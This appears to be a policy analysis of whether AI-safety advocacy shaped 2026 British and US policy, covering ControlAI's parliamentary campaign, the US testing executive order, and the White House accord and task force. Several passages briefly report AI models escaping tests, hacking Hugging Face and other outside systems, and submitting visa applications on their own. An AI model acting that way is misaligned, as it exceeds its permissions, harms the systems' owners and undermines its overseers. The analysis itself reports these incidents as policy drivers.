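Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models, and ControlAI's signatories want the government to keep that promise. No bill devoted to such regulation appears to have reached Parliament by early December 2026. In July, Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the science and technology department, which would have been expected to write one (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*), although Narayan, as AI minister, gained a place at the Cabinet table.

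The government instead tabled an amendment to the cyber security bill on 19 October to help it find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause goes further than that description suggests. By Smith's account, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. For instance, if a British energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could fall within the law as a critical supplier.

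The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as progressing through Parliament. If the bill becomes law with the clause intact, Britain will have some binding cyber security rules for AI developers, which are only part of what Labour promised.

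The government told MPs in June that its powers were adequate, then asked for more in the October clause. ControlAI might reasonably claim credit, but it was campaigning throughout, so its campaign doesn't easily explain why ministers changed their minds between June and October. Several other things did change in those months: a new prime minister took office, and OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company.

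The texts also don't suggest that the government drew on NC12. Sobel proposed a power to shut systems down, whereas the government chose powers to inspect and test them. Amendment 6, on the same June list of amendments in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), was a closer match. It would have required technical details of incidents involving AI to be sent to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours.

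ControlAI may have contributed by making ministers expect trouble in Parliament if they did nothing. An internal paper that cited the June debate as a reason for drafting the clause would be good evidence of this. The campaign has clearly reached the effort stage of Knott and Wildavsky's ladder, since MPs used the campaign's arguments to try to change a law. The evidence that it has reached the adoption stage is weak.

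### Eight other campaigns

lgonza compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns and found it among the fastest and most efficient.

| Campaign and starting year | Supporters | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Signed a statement on superintelligence |
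| Zero Hour, 2020 | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Joined a group with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | About 50 signatories | 3 years | 0.5–2, informally | Signed letters opposing net zero policies |
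| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge, 2025 | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Signed an online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote, 2023 | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Made a pledge as voters |
| Results UK, 1986 | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | Joined cross-party groups |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signed a parliamentary motion |

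The authors disclose their conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community and are members, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. Much of the data on the campaign also comes from ControlAI. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the authors published them so that others could criticise them. But the authors count as campaign partners, who come third in the Founders Pledge ranking of witnesses.

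ControlAI's recruitment rate compared with other campaigns depends on which lawmakers are counted. It recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, which lgonza considers probably the closest comparison. But ControlAI's total includes members of the devolved legislatures, and about half of its Westminster signatories are peers, who don't answer to voters. Counting only MPs, ControlAI and Zero Hour each recruited about 35 a year, and the People's Pledge recruited 87. Campaigns also tend to win over the most sympathetic people first, so comparing ControlAI's first 16 months with Zero Hour's five and a half years probably favours ControlAI.

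In ControlAI's favour, its subject was much less familiar to MPs. When Zero Hour began, Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. Hardly any legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI began its campaign. lgonza rates the issue's novelty as "very high". That rating is a little generous, since the campaign began more than a year after the Bletchley summit.

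Signing was also a bigger commitment in some campaigns than in others. lgonza classes ControlAI's request as demanding and membership of the Conservative Environment Network as easy, which seems right. But seven months after the People's Pledge began, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions by voting for a referendum, while nobody has had to rebel to support ControlAI so far.

The comparison's biggest limitation is its choice of campaigns. All eight were well known and relatively successful, which makes keeping up with them more impressive but makes the comparison nearly useless for predicting whether signatures will lead to a law. That would require a sample that included campaigns that collected signatures quickly and then failed, much as Baumgartner and colleagues sampled lobbyists' issues without regard to who had won.

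### When signatures come before a law

The Big Ask is the most encouraging precedent for ControlAI. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 to demand a law that would bind the government to cut carbon emissions. No country had such a law at the time. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined a coalition, and 412 MPs signed an early day motion, which MPs use to show support and the Commons almost never debates. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

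Signing an early day motion is about as easy as signing ControlAI's statement, so the Big Ask shows that such easy signatures can come before an important law. However, the 412 MPs who signed its motion made up 64% of the House. Labour held 355 of the 646 seats, so even if every other MP signed, at least 121 of the signatories were Labour MPs. Ministers therefore knew that a climate bill would pass easily and that many of their own MPs would be unhappy without one. Only about 46 MPs have signed ControlAI's statement, too few to put similar pressure on the government.

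The MPs had also signed up to something specific, a climate bill, and the government could satisfy them only by introducing one. ControlAI's signatories want "binding regulation", which could mean anything from a licensing system to a duty to report incidents, so a minister could claim that the October clause gives them what they asked for.

Even with the Big Ask, the signatures were only one of several causes of the climate bill. The government had published the Stern Review, its study of the economics of climate change, a few weeks before it announced the bill, and the Conservatives under David Cameron were competing for green voters. Constituents' letters may have mattered more than the motion, since an MP who receives hundreds of them has a reason to care about the issue after signing. ControlAI's UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, about a twentieth of the number of people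 who wrote for the Big Ask.

ControlAI reached the same point, 18 months in, in June 2026, when Narayan turned down NC12. Friends of the Earth had at least three times as many people working on Parliament and a public that already accepted the problem, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. But it shows that ControlAI is far from the position campaigners were in when signatures last helped to produce a law.

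### Ministers and backbenchers

From October 2024 to December 2025, by lgonza's count, British ministers disclosed at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department alone, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while organisations from outside the industry had 28 in total.

As lgonza acknowledges, this is not a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI mostly sought out backbenchers (MPs who hold no government post) and peers, while ministers meet companies as part of their job. Meetings also show only engagement, so neither ControlAI's 160 briefings nor the companies' 530 meetings prove that either group changed policy.

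The companies were talking to the people who make the decisions. British ministers introduce nearly all the bills that become law, control most of the Commons timetable, and can normally rely on their party's MPs to vote as instructed. A backbencher's support affects a minister's decision only if the minister needs the backbencher's vote, worries about the argument she will make, or expects her to have more power later. On 16 June the government won its narrowest vote by 84, so it did not need the votes of Sobel and his 11 co-sponsors.

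Ministers also have to weigh the drawbacks of regulation. Smith points out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cites research which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. An MP can sign a call for binding regulation without deciding how many delays to accept, but ministers who regulate will have to defend the delay if hospitals get a useful model six months late.

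There is still a good case for starting with backbenchers. They will meet small groups that ministers won't, and some of them will become ministers. Their support is also less likely to vanish when a government changes. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but a new prime minister took office in July. The companies' 314 meetings at the science and technology department also lost some of their value when Burnham broke up the department. ControlAI's signatories kept their seats and came from several parties, so the campaign kept most of its supporters. Their support is probably best seen as a chance of future influence, which could become valuable after an accident or in a closely divided Parliament but might never affect policy.

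### What funders count

Foundations need some measure of success to decide whether to fund this kind of work, and their decisions can determine which groups survive. The Center for AI Policy, an American group that lobbied Congress for strong laws against catastrophic AI risk, closed in 2025 after about two years because it could not raise enough money. Its staff had briefed congressional offices, drafted a licensing law for advanced AI, and endorsed about a dozen bills. One staff member later admitted that nobody really knows how much difference the work made.

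| What a funder might count | Center for AI Policy, about two years | ControlAI in the UK, 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 406 with congressional staff | More than 160 |
| Lawmakers who signed a statement | No comparable campaign | 125 |
| Edits that a bill's own authors accepted | Three cases | None known |
| Laws attributable to the group | None known | None known |

ControlAI ranks far ahead on signatures. The Center for AI Policy ranks higher on accepted edits, one of which expanded the powers of a safety office, and on the number of meetings, though these were mostly with staff. A funder who counted only laws would reject both groups. None of these rankings shows which group did more to make a good law likely, which is what a funder should want to know.

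lgonza concludes that giving ControlAI more money to brief lawmakers is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. This goes well beyond the evidence on recruitment, as the authors partly recognise when they write that the effect on enacted policy remains to be seen. Suppose that a donor puts the chance of a strong British law by 2030 at 20%. If ControlAI's work raised it to 21%, the campaign might be an excellent use of money. If the chance would have been 20% anyway, the campaign achieved nothing by this measure, and it could have collected 125 signatures in either case.

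Counting signatures can also distort the campaign. The easiest way for ControlAI to double its total would be to ask lawmakers to sign a weaker statement, perhaps one without the sentence about superintelligence. The total would then look better to funders, even though each signature would matter less to ministers.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, argues that funders should move money from research to advocacy. He estimates that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and that the typical congressional staffer may have only 20 or 30 minutes a year to think about AI. He thinks another report is less useful than someone who can explain the existing reports and turn them into draft laws, because good proposals don't spread by themselves. He also thinks Congress should be the main target, because no other institution can both overrule the largest AI companies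 and make lasting decisions.

He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some of the evidence supports it. DellaVigna and colleagues found that American cities usually failed to adopt even improvements they had tested themselves, so producing knowledge is clearly not enough. The Center's former staff estimated that advocacy receives less than 3% of AI safety funding. If that is roughly right, moving a modest amount of funding from research to advocacy would greatly expand advocacy and hardly affect research.

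The usual reply is that bad advocacy does more damage than bad research. A useless report wastes money, but a clumsy campaign can make AI safety a partisan cause or help pass a weak law that politicians then treat as settling the matter. Funders also struggle to tell good advocates from bad ones, partly because much of the work is private, so some fund only those who seem exceptionally good. Advocates answer that AI is becoming a political issue whether or not they take part, and that they can reduce the danger by working with both parties, as the Center for AI Policy tried to do.

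People familiar with the funders' thinking blamed the Center's failure to raise money more on its own problems than on any general dislike of advocacy. It had hired too fast, lacked technical expertise and lost two members of its founding team early on. Its closure is therefore weak evidence that funders undervalue advocacy, and it isn't evidence that advocacy doesn't work.

The difficulty of evaluating advocacy is also a poor reason to prefer AI policy research, since most of that research is meant to influence governments too. A think tank can count its publications more easily than ControlAI can measure its influence, but a publication is an even earlier step toward policy change than a lawmaker's signature. A funder who asks ControlAI which decision would have gone differently without its briefings should ask the think tank the same question about its reports.

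## The 2026 US executive order on testing advanced AI models

ControlAI ran a well-documented campaign, but nobody can trace a change in British policy to it. US policy clearly did change, but it is hard to tell what caused the change. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government test their most advanced models before release, though he had begun his second term by scrapping his predecessor's rules on safety testing. Safety advocates had asked for government testing for years, but most commentators attribute the order to the effect of a single AI model.

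### From scorn to a draft order

Three days after revoking Biden's 2023 order on AI, Trump signed a replacement about removing barriers to American leadership in the technology. His officials were openly scornful of safety concerns. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, on a "doomer industrial complex" that spread fear to get regulations it wanted. (A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.)

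The government never entirely stopped testing models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept it open, and leading companies continued to submit models to it voluntarily.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and let only selected organisations use it. About 50 companies had access by early May, according to Platformer, and the White House opposed a plan to admit about 70 more. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow "all lawful use" of its models, but other officials were now looking for ways around the label so that agencies could use Mythos.

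By then the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The Commerce Department meanwhile announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles rebuked him on social media. Agencies also fought over who would run the tests, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Under the draft that emerged in May, companies could voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release.

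### Twelve days

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of AI executives, but he called off the signing when some of them were already travelling to Washington. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had all spoken to him between the previous night and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

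Sacks had left his post in March but still attended briefings on the draft, where he reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. He later told Trump that voluntary vetting could become licensing in practice, and that a future administration might make the vetting compulsory. Kahn also mentions reported attempts to get Vance's staff to raise concerns with the president.

One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading. But he had been about to sign, and the objections are the only event that day in the reports that would explain why he stopped. This is much better evidence of influence than anything connecting *AI 2027* with Vance.

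The influence didn't last long. Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. On 1 June officials met at the White House, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the revised text that night and signed it the next day.

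The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The signed order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and Vance's former counsel, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war".

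Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* gives Sacks more credit. Its source said Sacks secured the 30-day limit, kept the scheme voluntary, and pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary, and BGR does not list the licensing clause among the changes. Sacks may have won those points earlier in the negotiations, or the source may have overstated his role.

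The cancellation therefore seems to have left advocates of testing with a 12-day delay and 60 fewer days of access. In Hall's terms, the cut from 90 days to 30 was a first-order change, an adjustment to a setting. The objectors were not solely responsible for the cut, because some people in industry had already been pushing for 14 days.

### What the order requires

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), places duties on federal agencies and none on AI companies. Within 30 days, agencies had to start strengthening their own computer systems and set up a clearinghouse for working with industry to find and fix software flaws. Within 60 days, they had to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered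 frontier models".

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30-day period is counted back from the model's release to other trusted partners, which could come well before its public release. WIRED instead describes the period as 30 days before public release.

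The order clearly reached the adoption stage, but its implementation is harder to judge. The framework was due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Six days after the deadline, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of the details remained confidential. To judge whether testing has made any model safer, an outsider would need to know which models the agencies tested and what the companies then changed.

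### The case for Mythos

The usual explanation for the order is Mythos. "What changed? Mythos," Platformer's columnist wrote in May, after disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The order's contents support this explanation. The testing covers only hacking, which was what alarmed officials about Mythos. If general arguments about AI risk had persuaded the administration, the testing would probably also cover biological weapons or loss of control.

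The order's list of operators that should get help with cyber defence fits this explanation especially well. It includes "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", almost the same organisations that Vance had worried about on his April call to AI executives, after a briefing on Mythos. The similarity doesn't prove the explanation, because anyone worried about small organisations with weak defences might make a similar list. But it is a closer match than any described so far between the order and a safety group's proposal.

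In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that Cairncross's office was discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Two unnamed sources said the framework was fairly far along, and one said work on it had begun before the release of Mythos.

If that source was right, Mythos did not start the administration's interest in testing. But the framework covered models that governments were going to use, and the order covers models that companies have not yet released to anyone, so Mythos could still explain why officials wanted access so early. The claim also comes from one anonymous person, who may have wanted the office to look foresighted.

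The administration might also have acted without Mythos. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly the same hacking abilities. Over the summer, models from several companies broke into outside systems during tests. One of these developments would likely have led to some kind of federal testing scheme by the autumn. Mythos is probably why the order came a few months earlier and focused narrowly on hacking.

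### Whether Mythos was an event or advocacy

Calling Mythos a focusing event is a problem because focusing events are usually things like accidents, which nobody arranges to change a policy. Anthropic built Mythos, decided to withhold it and wrote the first public account of what it could do. The company also favours regulation and benefits commercially from a reputation for building powerful models. Someone who shares Sacks's suspicions could say that the announcement was advocacy and influenced the government as a think tank's report might.

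Officials had reasons not to rely on Anthropic's word, which makes that view less persuasive. The government was defending its "supply chain risk" label in court and had little cause to trust the company. Platformer reported that the National Security Agency was itself using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Evidence that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities came partly from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no reason to advertise an American company's model.

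Anthropic's decision to restrict the model and publicise what it could do was partly advocacy, although the capability itself was an event. A less cautious company might have sold the same model without a warning, and officials would have learned what it could do from their own tests or a successful attack. Anthropic's choice probably made the government respond sooner. An evaluator can give the company some credit for that, but should not also count the announcement as independent evidence that the company's warnings were right.

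### Looking for safety organisations' texts

The order names no safety organisation, but presidents rarely cite think tanks in executive orders, so its contents are better evidence of influence. SB 1047, SB 53 and ControlAI's licensing proposal all identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, whereas the order relies on classified tests of hacking ability. It does not call for independent evaluators, and it specifically declines to authorise the licensing that some groups want.

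The order's term "covered frontier model" resembles the "covered model" of SB 1047, though American drafters use "covered" for almost anything a law applies to. "Trusted partners" more closely resembles the companies' own practice. Anthropic was already sharing Mythos with selected partners, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 through what Kahn calls a "trusted access" program.

Government access to models before release is the idea for which advocates can most plausibly claim credit, though many others had proposed it too. Companies promised early access at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The New York Times, quoted by Platformer, reported that the American review process could resemble one being developed in Britain. The warnings of 2023 probably helped turn Britain's taskforce towards safety, so they may have influenced US policy through Britain three years later.

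Influence through a chain like this is weaker than the influence at each step, given any plausible numbers. For illustration, suppose there is a 50% chance that Britain would have had no such testing body without the warnings, and a 20% chance that the American order would have lacked early access without the British example. The chance that the warnings made the difference by this route is then only about 10%.

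Two direct appeals came too late to have prompted the draft order. In the week of the planned signing, more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter organised by the conservative group Humans First. It urged Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. Officials had already spent weeks negotiating the order's text, so the letter could at most have made the order harder to abandon. On 22 May, the day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The poll could have helped revive the order, but WIRED's account of the revival mentions neither the poll nor the letter.

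An Axios source credited advocates with the order, calling it "just something doomers wanted", but meant this as an insult, so the remark is weak evidence of advocates' influence.

### Calls for a slowdown

In September the most prominent advocates were the heads of AI companies. Amodei argued in his essay that every leading company should act as if OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. Musk, who had objected to a voluntary testing scheme in May, replied, "Dario is right." Altman also agreed, though he later explained that by "pacing" he meant slower progress than would otherwise be possible, not stopping. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected these statements in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*.

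The summer's incidents are the obvious explanation for Musk's change of tone, though agreeing with an essay also required much less of him than the testing scheme might have.

Trump called the concerns a hoax and said only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried, and to stop pretending they needed permission. In late September Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Gold (2026) reported in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. The heads of three leading AI companies had his attention but had not changed his stated view.

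Public opinion gave the president a reason to act. In one poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Some Republicans in close races had also started to distance themselves from him. But AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues, so the November midterm elections did not force him to act.

### The accord

On 29 September Trump met AI company leaders at the White House, and together they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term he now wanted the government to use for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

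1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and to make sure they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. But the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into "laws or regulations" (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

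The accord is closer than the June order to what safety advocates had asked for. The order was about people who use AI to hack, while the accord also covers models that break into systems by themselves. It also calls for companies to monitor "alignment", a term from AI safety research that does not appear in the order. Between June and September, several signatories had disclosed that their own models had broken into systems by themselves, and these incidents explain the change well. The vocabulary for describing them already existed, partly because researchers had spent years on the problem.

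The idea of an outside auditor is harder to trace. ARI and other groups had asked the Senate for mandatory independent evaluation 13 days earlier, but the pause letter had already asked for audits in 2023, and SB 1047 would have required them. The four layers also resemble how American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and the board's independent audit committee. Days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to chair his AI task force. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees those arrangements. This makes a source in corporate finance at least as plausible as one in AI safety, though it doesn't show that Clayton helped write the accord.

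The company heads' main request was for a slowdown, which none of the four layers requires. They also wanted federal legislation, but received only an acknowledgement that it might make sense in the future.

### A task force and some deadlines

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. A test model at Anthropic had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and the task force soon told all AI companies to report and correct such behaviour immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but reports of the warning mention no penalty.

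On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. It asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). This in effect made loss of control an official subject of study. One of the advisers is Sacks, who joined their council after leaving his White House post.

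Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other problems. Participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

On 3 December the task force and the signatories agreed on dates for the accord, with Musk's SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by that date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says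 AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the agreed dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

| Step in 2026 | Who is bound | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Federal agencies; companies may take part | Adoption, with implementation mostly hidden |
| Company heads' calls for a slowdown, September | Nobody; these are statements | Reception: Trump heard them and rejected them |
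| Accord, 29 September | Nobody; the companies made a voluntary promise | Effort: the White House used its influence to get the promise |
| Demand for incident reports, October | Companies, though no penalty is known | Effort |
| Charter and risk report, 15 October | Officials and advisers | Adoption, but only of a plan to study the subject |
| Deadlines, 3 December | Nobody; the companies added dates to their promise | Early implementation of a voluntary promise |

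Only the executive order and the task force's decisions of 15 October are policy changes, and neither compels a company to do anything. The promises may still matter, because a company that has publicly hired an auditor may find it embarrassing to ignore the findings, and Congress could later write the practice into law. But the accord could also make a law less likely, since politicians can now point to it when someone asks for compulsory audits.

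### Two accounts of the advocates' part

People sympathetic to the advocates can explain the order in Kingdon's terms. For years, researchers and campaigners had argued that governments should test advanced models, and they had helped to create institutions that could do it. When Mythos frightened officials, they could draw on this earlier work. Axios noted that many of the ideas under consideration in May were already in Biden's order, and the government still had a testing centre that had begun as the AI Safety Institute. Without these precedents, the White House might have taken much longer than two months to respond, or chosen a cruder measure, such as an open-ended ban on releasing models like Mythos.

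In the rival account, the advocates had very little influence. They had made their arguments throughout 2025, and the administration had mocked them. It acted only when a model could hack well enough to threaten banks and hospitals, and it widened its concern only after models had broken into real systems. The people who set the order's terms had personal access to the president. Three of them delayed the order, and three senior officials revived it. Michael Kleinman, who leads US policy at the Future of Life Institute, had every reason to credit campaigners, but after the cancellation he predicted that pressure would keep building because of public opinion and further models like Mythos.

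The second account explains the timing and the bargaining much better. It is weaker on why the government chose to test models before release rather than do something else, which is where the first account is most convincing. But safety advocates share the credit for that contribution with the Biden administration, the British government and the companies, all of which had worked on early access to models. It therefore seems reasonable to give the advocates modest credit for the options available to officials and almost none for the decision to act in June. They may deserve slightly more for the accord, which is closer to what they requested but less binding than the order.

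Several records could change this judgement. The most useful would be a version of the cyber office's framework from before April. If it already included access to unreleased models, Mythos matters less than most people think, and the documents its drafters consulted matter more. Emails between Anthropic and officials would show whether the government tested Mythos before or after becoming alarmed. The drafts from May would show which concessions Sacks won and when. For the accord, a draft showing who added the outside auditor would be more useful than public statements.

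Few of these records are likely to appear soon. Agencies can withhold internal drafts and advice when they answer freedom-of-information requests. The public cannot request a president's own records until five years after he leaves office, which for Trump would normally mean January 2034.
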